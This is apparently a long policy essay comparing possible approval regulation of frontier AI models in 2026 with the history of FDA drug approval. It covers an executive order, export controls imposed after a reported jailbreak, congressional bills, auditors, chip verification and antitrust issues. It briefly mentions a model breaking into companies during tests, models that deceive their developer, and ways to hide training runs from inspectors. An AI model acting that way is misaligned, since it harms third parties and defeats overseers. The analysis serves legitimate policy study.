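The White House's signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process for developers. For example, a developer training a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws can ask the government whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency (NSA) tests the model's cyber abilities on a classified benchmark, and the agency's director decides after consulting other officials. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners are meant to use the model to better defend critical infrastructure.

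Public release comes after the partner stage, and the order does not limit how long that stage lasts. A developer that follows the whole process could therefore wait much longer than 30 days to reach ordinary customers.

The order does not require the government to give a verdict or take any other action when the 30 days end, and a developer whose model had done badly could lawfully proceed. On paper, this gives the government less power than the FDA has over an application to begin human trials, which the agency can put on hold. The order again states that it does not authorise any compulsory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also contains a clause, common in executive orders, stating that it creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a developer could not rely on the order in court if officials kept its model for 60 days.

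Lawyers who advise technology companies doubted that the scheme would stay voluntary in practice. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warned that developers might not know beforehand whether a model met a classified threshold, and that the public would have no chance to comment on the threshold. The firm also expected that wide participation could turn the voluntary scheme into a standard that everyone had to meet. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at another firm, Skadden, found no penalty for staying out, but they thought that a company that did so might lose government contracts, early access to federal cybersecurity resources or the chance to become a trusted partner. Neither firm listed export controls among the risks.

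### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

In June, after Anthropic had decided to widen access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States. Export controls normally keep sensitive goods and know-how from reaching other countries, but American rules can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

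Anthropic found the restriction on foreign users so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone, according to Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. To comply, an online service would have to check the citizenship of each user, and a business that had built a product on the model would have to check its customers too.

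The government was concerned about a reported jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Another company had raised the issue, and the public learned of it from the press. Anthropic said it had already tested the model with government officials, who had assured the company that the model was safe. According to Londoño, the government then justified the controls with verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation. Anthropic had to negotiate privately to have the controls lifted. Fable 5 was available again by mid-July, with new safeguards that limited its abilities and more often sent users' requests to weaker models.

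OpenAI's case involved less overt compulsion. The company delayed the rollout of GPT-5.6 to meet what Londoño calls a reported request from the White House. A company that has seen or can imagine the possible consequences of refusing has good reason to comply, but OpenAI may also have had its own reasons for the delay.

The export controls on Fable 5 resembled a drug recall, since the model was already in use. The delay of GPT-5.6, which had not reached the market, is the better example of a de facto approval requirement.

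Londoño concludes that the voluntary scheme had become "a licensing system in disguise". He expects companies that avoid the government's tests to face retaliation. His account gives this prediction little support, because Anthropic says it had taken part in the tests. Other developers could draw the more discouraging conclusion that satisfying the government's testers did not protect a model from a ban soon afterwards.

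Londoño's complaint about procedure is stronger. He opposes FDA-style approval, but he argues that a system set up by Congress would at least give companies public reasons for decisions, a chance to appeal and some idea of what officials may do. He also accuses the FDA of imposing extra reviews on drugs for political motives, so by his own reasoning a statute can limit arbitrary decisions but not always prevent them.

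The administration rejected the comparison with drug approval. "There will not be an FDA for AI," Krishnan told the Financial Times on 3 July, PYMNTS reported. He argued that a central agency requiring companies to bring "a team of lawyers" before each release would put "sand in the gears" of progress. According to the same report, the government had only weeks earlier forced Anthropic to withdraw its latest Mythos model and had paused the launch of GPT-5.6.

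Krishnan was right about the institutions, since the United States had no approval agency, application procedure or statute. But Londoño was complaining about effects, and customers had lost access to Fable 5 even though no such agency existed.

### A framework that the public could not read

The June order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to create the benchmark and design the voluntary framework. Three days before the deadline, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary.

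On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss it with industry partners the next day. More than five weeks later, CBS News reported that the White House had still not published it. Companies invited to the meeting could ask how the review would work, but a start-up planning its first frontier model, or a hospital deciding whether to depend on the next version of a service, could not.

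The White House then announced a second order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported on 29 September that the vice president had praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

In early December, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This moved the administration closer to compulsory testing, but an auditor who finds a serious fault may have no power to stop the release. The requirement also leaves largely open what the auditor will see, and METR's experience at Anthropic showed how much an outside reviewer's conclusions can depend on access. About four weeks is a short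 time to find a competent auditor, agree on access to confidential systems and check for conflicts of interest.

### The practice compared with drug approval

Of the parts that make up approval regulation, the American practice of summer 2026 had only the power to stop a release:

| Question | Drug approval | The June order as written | Practice in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the firm run tests? | Yes | No | Not by law |
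| Is there a public standard? | Yes, in law and guidance | No, only a classified threshold for cyber ability | No |
| Can the government stop a release? | Yes | No | In effect, yes |
| Must it give reasons? | Yes, to the sponsor | No | No; it gave Anthropic verbal evidence |
| Can the firm appeal? | Yes, through a hearing and then a court | The order creates no right to | Anthropic negotiated privately |

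The last row may partly reflect the legal tool the government chose. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main export control statute for commercial technology, exempts decisions made under it from the usual rules on court review of federal agencies. If the government relied on that Act, Anthropic could have challenged the controls on constitutional grounds but on few others.

The missing features matter to safety as well as to fairness, because a veto makes the released products safer only to the extent that it is based on evidence about them. In the earlier example, 45 safe products and 10 dangerous ones out of 100 pass a test, so 82% of the products that pass are safe. If officials then blocked 30% of these products for reasons unrelated to safety, on average 31.5 safe and 7 dangerous ones would remain, and the share of safe products would still be 82%. A second independent test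 would instead raise the share to 95%, because it would remove 8 of the 10 dangerous products and only 4.5 of the 45 safe ones.

The government had some evidence about Fable 5, the reported jailbreak, but outsiders cannot tell how serious the jailbreak was or whether rival models that stayed on sale had similar weaknesses. Most safeguards fail against someone who tries hard enough, so a report that one model's safeguards failed is weak evidence that it is more dangerous than the others.

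Secrecy also weakens the effect a veto should have on a developer's own testing. Under the theory of approval, it is better to announce the standard in advance. A developer that has to guess the standard may put its effort into relations with officials instead of testing. A classified benchmark need not cause this problem if the government tells developers which level of ability leads to which restrictions.

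Informal action is fast, and the history of drug law offers some support for it. When the FDA recovered the poisonous sulfanilamide in 1937, it had no power to remove a drug for being unsafe. It relied on a labelling rule instead, because the manufacturer had called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not. Export controls fitted the Fable jailbreak about as badly, since an American could presumably use the same technique as a foreigner. Using the wrong law can be defensible in an emergency if no suitable law exists. But Congress passed a suitable law for drugs in 1938, and the FDA no longer had to rely on labelling violations to remove unsafe ones.

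### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating frontier models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, who write for the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in who runs the tests and in whether a developer must wait for an answer:

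| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs approval first |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a model |
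| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Independent verification organisations | The government can block a dangerous model |

An independent verification organisation is a government-recognised private body that tests or audits developers. If it does the testing and the government makes the decision, the division of work resembles the one in drug law.

#### The MONITOR Act

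In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as a way to oversee the "most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development. It is the closest of the three to drug approval because an advanced model could not be released without consent. Hashim and colleagues call it a licensing regime, but the permission would apply to each model rather than to the developer.

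They also think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. This is true of the power to stop a release, but the bill would change the developer's position considerably, because evaluation would become a legal duty and officials would no longer have to rely on powers under export law. Whether developers would also get useful reasons for decisions and a fair appeal depends on the procedure Congress writes into the bill.

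#### The SAFE AI Act

The three sponsors published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties for violations, and an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Maloy said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before a system is widely used.

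Hashim and colleagues report that the discussion draft would place government evaluators inside developers to test models before internal as well as external deployment. A rule that applied only to sales would not cover internal deployment. The draft would also require models to meet government safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

Two other parts of the draft go well beyond drug approval. The first would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as the companies that Claude broke into during tests. The second would let CAISI require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow or the resources that go into them. The FDA can stop a company from testing a drug on people, but it can't order the company to discover drugs more slowly. CAISI could also require a set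 level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues take to mean that it could ban fully automated AI research.

Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three proposals, but it might be less of an approval regime than the MONITOR Act. If a model that met the standards could be sold unless the Secretary objected, the proposal would be closer to a notification system, like the 1938 drug law.

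Hashim and colleagues see the timetable as the main weakness. The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost at once, but most other measures would start after 18 months. A developer that releases six models a year would release nine in that time.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act with Rep. Lori Trahan in July. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Trahan's office, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have written the rules, received incident reports and licensed the verification organisations. The Under Secretary would have had 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and rules for the organisations that check them. Developers would then have needed more time to comply.

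*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version, notes that it would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. The commentary also notes that the July version let anyone report an incident to the Under Secretary in confidence but did not stop a company from firing an employee who did so. Employees may be the only people outside management who know that a developer has hidden a failed test, so without this protection the regulator would have received less information.

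Hashim and colleagues describe the revised bill as the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The government could still block a dangerous model. But a developer would know less about what it had to prove, which was also a problem with the White House's informal reviews.

#### Who has to convince whom

Anthropic circulated its own, weaker bill in October. The Next Web reported that the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This reverses the burden of proof in drug law, where the company has to convince the regulator.

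The burden of proof affects which products the government can block. In the running example, the regulator should refuse any product with more than a 20% chance of being dangerous. If the government must convince a court that a product is more likely than not to be dangerous, it can block only those with more than a 50% chance. A product with a 35% chance would go on sale, even though releasing it would do more harm than good on average. Blocking a product would be harder still under Anthropic's draft, because the danger would have to be both catastrophic and imminent.

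Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, goes further and argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The United States has no approval law, but officials have already stopped releases by other means. If a statute set out a specific procedure for blocking models, a court might decide that it had replaced those means.

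None of these proposals is likely to become law soon in its present form. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Democrats sponsor most of these proposals and will control the next Congress, but Trump could veto what it passes.

### Evidence on the three conditions

In 2026, the American government got early access to frontier models without a law requiring it. Görgen reports that CAISI had nominally carried out 40 pre-release evaluations by May. That month it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but it removed the details from its website within days. Access did not guarantee that testers would find important problems. If Anthropic's account is right, officials had examined its model and were satisfied, and the jailbreak was discovered through another company. Observability therefore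 has to include a way for outsiders to report problems, as doctors report side effects after a drug goes on sale.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the government's tests were poor or the jailbreak was hard to find. Görgen points out that the FDA takes public comments on its rules and publishes its evaluations, whereas intelligence agencies classify their work by default. The NSA's knowledge of cyberattacks is a fair reason to involve it, but an approval regulator learns partly from outside criticism of its past decisions, which is impossible if its evaluations stay secret.

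Officials could easily identify the responsible firms, because Anthropic and OpenAI each controlled access to their own models, but identifying the product was harder. Fable 5 returned under the same name with tighter safeguards and more frequent use of weaker models, so in practice the government had accepted a service with particular safeguards. That acceptance would mean little if Anthropic later loosened the safeguards or if someone stole the weights.

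The June scheme only partly identified the harm. Its classified benchmark measures cyber ability, so a model that could help make a biological weapon, or that tended to deceive its developer, would not qualify on those grounds.

Informal control was possible because the industry was concentrated in a few companies. The White House could invite the heads of the leading developers to a signing, discuss the framework with the industry at one meeting and settle the Fable case through private talks. Close ties between the industry and the White House also let a few businessmen reach the president before he was due to sign the May order, which is one reason to want procedures that do not depend on personal access to him.

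Nobody can tell from these few months whether the interventions made anyone safer, because nobody saw what users would have done with Fable 5 during the weeks it was offline, and there was no comparable model that the government deliberately left alone. The two interventions are also a poor guide to how officials would deal with a developer that had already published its weights. Both were by one administration and involved large American companies that sell access through their own servers, and the government could take Fable 5 away from its users because Anthropic could switch it off.

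The effect of approval on how developers test their models would take longer to see. Drug companies change their research because they expect the same agency to judge their next product by roughly the same rules. Between May and December 2026, the White House withdrew one order, signed two, finished a framework it did not publish and set a deadline for audits. A developer starting work on a model in that period could not have known which rules would apply when the model was ready.

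Other governments also cannot yet provide evidence of how a settled approval regime would work. Levi and colleagues think Britain's AI Security Institute has a more institutionalised role than the US government has under its own scheme, but neither Britain nor the EU requires developers to get government consent before releasing a model.

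## Whether the missing conditions could be created later

Supporters of approval can accept that frontier AI fits the drug model badly today and still argue that the fit could improve. Their argument has four steps:

1. American drug approval did not begin with visible trials, well-defined products and a small group of known sponsors.
2. Law, patents and medical science created much of what was missing.
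3. Governments and companies could take comparable measures for AI.
4. A poor fit today therefore does not show that approval would fail later.

Even if every step of the argument is right and somebody could create the conditions, it doesn't follow that anybody will do so in time.

### How drugs came to meet the conditions

The American drug market was hard to regulate around 1900. FDA historian Suzanne Junod reports in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* that "patent medicines" made up 72% of drug sales by then. Despite the name, only their labels and bottles had legal protection, and many makers kept their recipes secret.

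The first gatekeeper for American drugs was a private council that the American Medical Association (AMA) set up in 1905. It charged manufacturers a fee to check their drugs' ingredients and safety, and only drugs with its seal could be advertised in the association's journal. But firms could sell drugs without the seal, and the council had neither the authority to demand clinical studies nor the money to run them. Marks (1987) nevertheless argued in *Ideas as reforms* that private bodies, above all this council, shaped American drug policy in the first half of the twentieth century. In his later book *The Progress of Experiment*, Marks treats drug regulation and the reform of medical practice as parts of the same history.

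Federal officials had evidence of harm before they had the power to act on it. In the 1930s they seized Banbar, a diabetes remedy made of milk sugar and the plant horsetail. The law required them to prove that the seller meant to defraud his customers. He produced thank-you letters, and officials matched a sample of them with the writers' death certificates, which listed diabetes as the cause of death. The court still found no intent to defraud, and Banbar stayed on sale until the 1938 Act.

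That Act required each firm to tell the FDA what its drug contained, how it made the drug and what clinical studies it had done. The agency now had a defined product and a named sponsor, but it still saw little of the trials. William Goodrich, later the FDA's chief counsel, recalled that a company's doctor would hand out samples and get back letters such as "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine." More than twenty years after Congress had required applications, thalidomide's American sponsor sent samples to thousands of doctors, some of whom did not realise the drug was experimental, and the FDA could not tell who was taking it.

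In 1963 the FDA began requiring notice before human testing, which made trials visible to it, and defined the three phases. The standard of evidence took longer to establish. British researchers had shown the value of assigning patients at random in a 1948 trial of streptomycin, a tuberculosis drug that was too scarce to give to everyone. Yet one expert estimated in 1951 that 45% of clinical trials had no control group. In 1962 Congress required "adequate and well-controlled" studies without defining them, and the FDA supplied a definition only in 1970, 32 years after it began reviewing drugs. Meanwhile, the FDA had to review again the drugs it had approved on safety alone, and it eventually found more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective.

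Regulators had less to create to identify the product, because a molecule has a structure regardless of the law. They still had to decide which differences between products mattered. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Reason's review of Carpenter's history of the FDA, recounts how manufacturers objected when the agency demanded new trials for lower doses of approved drugs.

Regulators use bioequivalence to decide whether a generic drug counts as the same medicine as the original. Carpenter and Tobbell's *Bioequivalence* describes this standard as a joint creation of regulators and scientists. In the usual test, volunteers take both products and researchers compare how much of the drug reaches the blood. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two amounts must lie between 80% and 125%.

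Patents helped too, because they require the inventor to publish what the product is and give one firm the sole right to sell it for some years. The regulator therefore deals with a single sponsor, which has a way to recover the cost of trials. But patents also rewarded trivial changes. Witnesses at Senator Kefauver's hearings said that many new drugs were combinations of old ones, which gave their makers longer protection.

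This history is strong evidence that law and science made drug trials observable and gave regulators usable endpoints, but weaker evidence that they can create a stable product where none exists. Carpenter (2007) argues in *Reputation and Power* that a veto before sale lets an agency with modest resources influence research far beyond its own offices. According to a former FDA employee's review of the book in Asterisk, he calls part of this influence conceptual power, the ability to define the terms in which an industry thinks. On this account, the veto came before several of the conditions for good approval and brought them about, so a government that waited for all three conditions before adopting approval might wait indefinitely.

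But the FDA could take decades to learn how to run a trial because human bodies, unlike AI models, stayed the same. The conditions also did not appear automatically, and Carpenter disputes the common view that disasters alone produced the laws. The Kefauver bill was failing in Congress when the senator's own subcommittee leaked the story of Frances Kelsey and thalidomide to the *Washington Post*. The disaster helped because officials and their allies already had a bill ready.

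### What governments could build

*Certified Safe* lists what must exist before approval can work. Salvador considers three tasks urgent: better evaluations, a specification of when a model is ready for release, and better ways to track computing power. Four others, including whistleblower protections and secure handling of developers' secrets, can wait until approval begins. Governments have at least six ways to start.

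A duty to report large training runs would mainly improve observability. President Biden's revoked order and the EU's notification rule are simple versions of such a duty. Under Salvador's scheme, a developer would need authorisation before training and would have to predict how the model's abilities would grow. The regulator could then check these predictions during training. Suppose the developer predicts a range for each of five checkpoints, with 90% confidence in each. If the ranges are sound and the errors independent, there is less than a 1% chance that three or more results will fall outside them. If that happened, the regulator would have reason to doubt that the developer understood its model, although the evidence would be weaker if one early surprise had thrown off all the later predictions.

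A duty to report training runs above a size threshold would be easy to introduce because developers already know the size of their runs, but it would miss any dangerous model trained below the threshold. A House bill from June would instead make developers report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Progress in Congress has been slow. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

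Cloud companies could check who their customers are, as banks do before opening an account. This would help a regulator identify the firm responsible for a training run and reveal some unreported runs. The Commerce Department proposed such checks for foreign customers in January 2024 but had not finalised the rule when Biden left office. The checks would not reach developers that own their data centres, such as Google and Meta, and a customer could hide behind a front company. Even a chip seller may lose track of its chips. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that he said he had not known about the diversion.

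Verification built into chips would be harder to evade. In one design, each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model it is training and signs the record with a key that the owner cannot read. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a hidden run used 3% of the chips in a data centre, a random sample of 100 would include at least one from that run about 95% of the time.

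The method depends on a complete list of chips and is the least mature of the six. Chips already in use would also remain a problem for years. If the world's AI computing power tripled every year and every new chip had the feature, older chips would make up only a ninth of the total after two years. But the computing power that the five leading American developers used at the end of 2025 would be enough for at least 100 simultaneous runs of the size that triggers California's law.

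Registering models would make them easier to identify. Each entry could list a fingerprint of the weights, the model they derive from, the responsible firm and the tools the model may use. China has required providers of public chatbots to register them since 2023, though its checks largely concern forbidden content. A register would be little use if every small update needed a new entry, so regulators would need a test, like bioequivalence for drugs, of whether an updated model is similar enough to keep its existing entry.

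Part of this is feasible. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of one class of requests. To show that an update has not raised the rate to 1.5%, a developer would need to test each version on roughly 6,800 independent requests, which is inexpensive. But a model's answers to one class of requests predict little about the rest of its behaviour, whereas a drug's level in the blood predicts most of what the drug will do. Two versions could pass a hundred such comparisons and still differ in some way that nobody thought to test. Anonymous copies of open-weight models would also stay off the register.

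Resident auditors would let a regulator see raw results and internal deployment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and bank supervisors work inside the largest banks. The closest equivalent in AI is METR's recent access to Anthropic. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to hire external auditors, whose work should soon provide more experience. An auditor who works with the same engineers for years may start to share their assumptions, and one paid by the developer has an incentive to keep the contract. Rotation and public funding would reduce these risks, though each new auditor would have to learn the developer's systems.

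Incident reporting would help regulators learn which harms to look for, but the AMA's experience is a warning against relying on voluntary reports. When it gave up much of its drug testing in the 1950s, it started a registry of adverse drug reactions but could not require anyone to report. Several AI laws do require reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, points out that California's decisions on how to enforce SB 53 may influence other governments because the state acted early.

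A rise in reports could mean more incidents or better reporting. A second, independent source can help show which. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, outside researchers find 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The developers reported half of the incidents the researchers found, so their 40 are probably about half of all incidents. That suggests a total of about 80, with about 30 on neither list. The true total may be higher, because both lists are likely to contain the most conspicuous incidents.

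### What the industry could supply

Rising costs already limit the number of companies that can build frontier models. Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reported in April that OpenAI had raised $122 billion, which few newcomers could match. This concentration doesn't depend on any law, but it will last only as long as frontier models stay expensive to build and nobody gives one away.

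Shared test standards would help identify harms and make results from different developers comparable. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the September accord between the White House and the industry commits its signatories to independent audits and internal controls. Stan reports that the companies have set dates in January for control standards.

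Companies would have more reason to follow a standard if they lost something by ignoring it, as drug firms did when they could not advertise in the AMA's journals without its seal. Cloud companies or large customers could create similar pressure by refusing AI models that had not passed. Such an arrangement can fail, because a private gatekeeper that earns money from the products it screens has a constant incentive to screen less. After the AMA dropped its seal, advertising revenue in its journals grew enormously.

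Insurers are another possible source of pressure. An insurer has to know which product it is covering, which harms count and who will pay, so writing policies could produce some of the definitions that a regulator needs. Insurers could also charge developers less if they have better evidence. Insurance works best for moderate, frequent losses. If a cyberattack caused $100 billion of damage and the policy paid at most $1 billion, the insurer would care about the likelihood of an attack but would bear only a hundredth of the cost. Insurers would also struggle to set a premium for a disaster that has never occurred, and a single flaw in a popular model could bring claims from thousands of customers at once.

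### Agreements between developers

Developers could also agree among themselves to test more or to slow down. A company acting alone may fear that its rivals will pass it. Cravath (2026) reported in February that Anthropic would no longer commit to unilaterally delaying potentially dangerous research if it believed it lacked a significant lead.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing progress for the sake of safety. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers. They argue that an agreement to progress more slowly than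 competition would require makes subscriptions worth less.

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically, and judge others by weighing their effects on competition. Claiming that an agreement protects public safety is a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

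The subscribers must first prove that an agreement existed. Four executives who publicly endorse the same idea have not necessarily made a deal, though the complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers asked the government to support a slowdown. An agreement to test models in a certain way or share incident reports would be easier to defend than one on the pace of development, because each company could still sell what it liked. Miller, a lawyer, finds in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies already have more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests.

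Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption were sincere (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

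Most of the antitrust specialists who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an antitrust exemption, but they saw value in official guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. One said industries had a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the developers had shown that they would not act safely without pressure, and concluded that the best policy was regulation before release.

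The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone or to companies asking Congress for regulation. A victory for them would therefore prevent private agreements on pace but would not affect an approval law, because a developer that waits to comply with a statute has not conspired with anyone.

### What could undo the conditions

Meanwhile, other trends are making frontier AI harder to regulate. As the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls, more developers reach it, and each release of open weights adds users whom no developer can monitor.

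Training spread over many sites would weaken observability in particular. Ordinary training requires chips to exchange data constantly, so they usually sit close together. Newer methods let each site train separately for many steps and then share its changes to the model. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used such a method to train a fairly small model on computers in several countries.

The run described earlier, with 30,000 chips drawing 40 megawatts, could then be split among 40 sites, each with 750 chips drawing one megawatt. None of them would stand out from an ordinary business data centre. If the looser connection wasted a fifth of the computing power, training would take 120 days instead of 96, a delay that a developer with something to hide might gladly accept. Splitting up the run would hide it from inspectors who look for large buildings, but it would be much less effective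 against a good record of chip sales, because the developer would still have to obtain 30,000 chips.

Open weights have no comparable remedy. A later law could make the original developer responsible for what it publishes, but it could not restore control over weights that people have already copied. Measures to preserve identifiability therefore lose much of their value if they take effect only after a dangerous model has been released.

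### Acting early or late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is young, society could easily change it but does not know which changes it needs. By the time the harms are clear, the economy depends on the technology so much that changing it is slow and expensive.

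Suppose a well-designed approval rule would be worth 100 today but only 40 in five years, because by then businesses will depend on products that the rule would have kept off the market. If legislators have a 50% chance of designing the rule well today and a 90% chance in five years, acting now is worth 50 on average and waiting is worth 36. If their chance today is only 30%, acting now is worth 30, so waiting is better. The example assumes that a bad rule does nothing, but a rule that drove developers abroad or protected incumbents would do harm, which strengthens the case for waiting.

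Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. On that principle, legislators should introduce reporting duties, registers and auditors before a veto. These measures are easy to abolish if they prove useless, and in the meantime legislators learn from them what a good rule would look like.

The history of drug regulation gives some reason to doubt this sequence. Firms did not routinely run good trials under the AMA's seal or the weak federal review that began in 1938. They routinely produced good evidence only when they could not sell drugs without it. A government that begins with disclosure may have a large archive after five years, but only of what developers chose to measure.

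Starting late would also have different consequences for AI than for drugs. The FDA could review older drugs after 1962 because each had a known manufacturer and doctors could prescribe something else. The review took about two decades and left most useful medicines in place. A regulator that tried the same with AI might find the old models on millions of private computers. A late rule would have a much better chance of working for models that developers keep on their own servers, since the developers can still change or withdraw them.

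### Signs of change

Whether AI is moving towards the conditions for approval or away from them should become visible in a few places:

| Condition | Signs of strengthening | Signs of weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Developers file test plans in advance; auditors see failed tests; fewer incidents turn up that nobody had reported | Large runs move to many small sites; chips go missing; developers withhold more from auditors |
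| Identifiability | Testers agree on when two versions of a model are equivalent; courts or laws settle who answers for altered models; insurers put prices on specific harms | Models keep learning while in use; anonymous copies take a growing share of use; tests of one version stop predicting the next |
| Concentration | Leading Chinese developers stop publishing weights; followers fall further behind on private tests of dangerous abilities | A cheap training run reproduces a dangerous ability; more independent developers reach the frontier |

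Some of these signs are easy to misread. A merger between two leading developers would reduce the number of applicants without making it harder for others to follow. A developer that files every test plan may have moved its more revealing experiments elsewhere.

The conditions can also weaken after a regulator establishes them. The share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006, after the painkiller Vioxx turned out to cause heart attacks and strokes. The agency kept its legal veto throughout, but if Carpenter is right that its power depends on its reputation, a loss of trust makes it harder for the agency to demand evidence that firms do not want to provide.

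## Designing and testing an approval institution for AI

A government can regulate AI without copying everything the FDA does. The AI Now Institute divides the FDA's work into three parts: deciding which drugs may go on sale (the veto), monitoring them afterwards, and making companies produce knowledge about them. A government could copy only the last part, as the disclosure laws in California and New York roughly do. It could also require approval for a few dangers and leave the rest to the courts, or try a veto for two years and then drop it.

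The institute draws lessons from the FDA but does not want to copy it, partly because AI has no equivalent of the doctors and insurers who can turn down a bad drug after approval. A bank that buys a model to judge loan applications does not owe the applicants the duty that a doctor owes a patient. For general-purpose models, the institute suggests financial regulation as a possible guide, since financial regulators rehearse crises in advance and deal with failures that spread through a whole system. It would still require developers to document their general-purpose models, including the training data, so that people evaluating a hospital's or an employer's product have information to work from.

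### Approval, withdrawal and liability

Rules that apply after release, such as withdrawal and liability, also affect what a firm does beforehand. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) works out how best to combine these rules with approval. In its model, a product is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. Before release, the firm pays for research and everyone sees the results. After release, more evidence arrives at no direct cost, but a bad product does harm for as long as it stays on sale.

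Under the ideal policy, the firm abandons its research if the probability that the product is good falls to a low cut-off, and releases the product if the probability rises to a high one. It withdraws a released product if the probability falls to a third cut-off between these two. The rules that bring a real firm closest to this policy depend on how much of a good product's benefit the firm keeps.

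Suppose a product earns its maker 10 a year whether it is good or bad. If it is bad, society, including the firm, loses 40 a year. If it is good and the firm keeps the entire benefit, society gains the same 10. Liability alone is then enough to align the firm's interests with society's, because a court can charge the firm 50 a year for a bad product, so that the firm also gains 10 or loses 40.

Now suppose a good product is worth 30 a year, of which 20 goes to people who never pay the firm. Ignoring the value of waiting to learn more, society breaks even when the product is 57% likely to be good, but a firm facing the same damages needs 80%. The firm will therefore give up on research too early and withdraw products too soon. Cutting the damages to about 23 lowers the firm's break-even point to 57%. But the firm then has only a third of society's stake in the outcome and still pays for all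 the research, so it does too little research.

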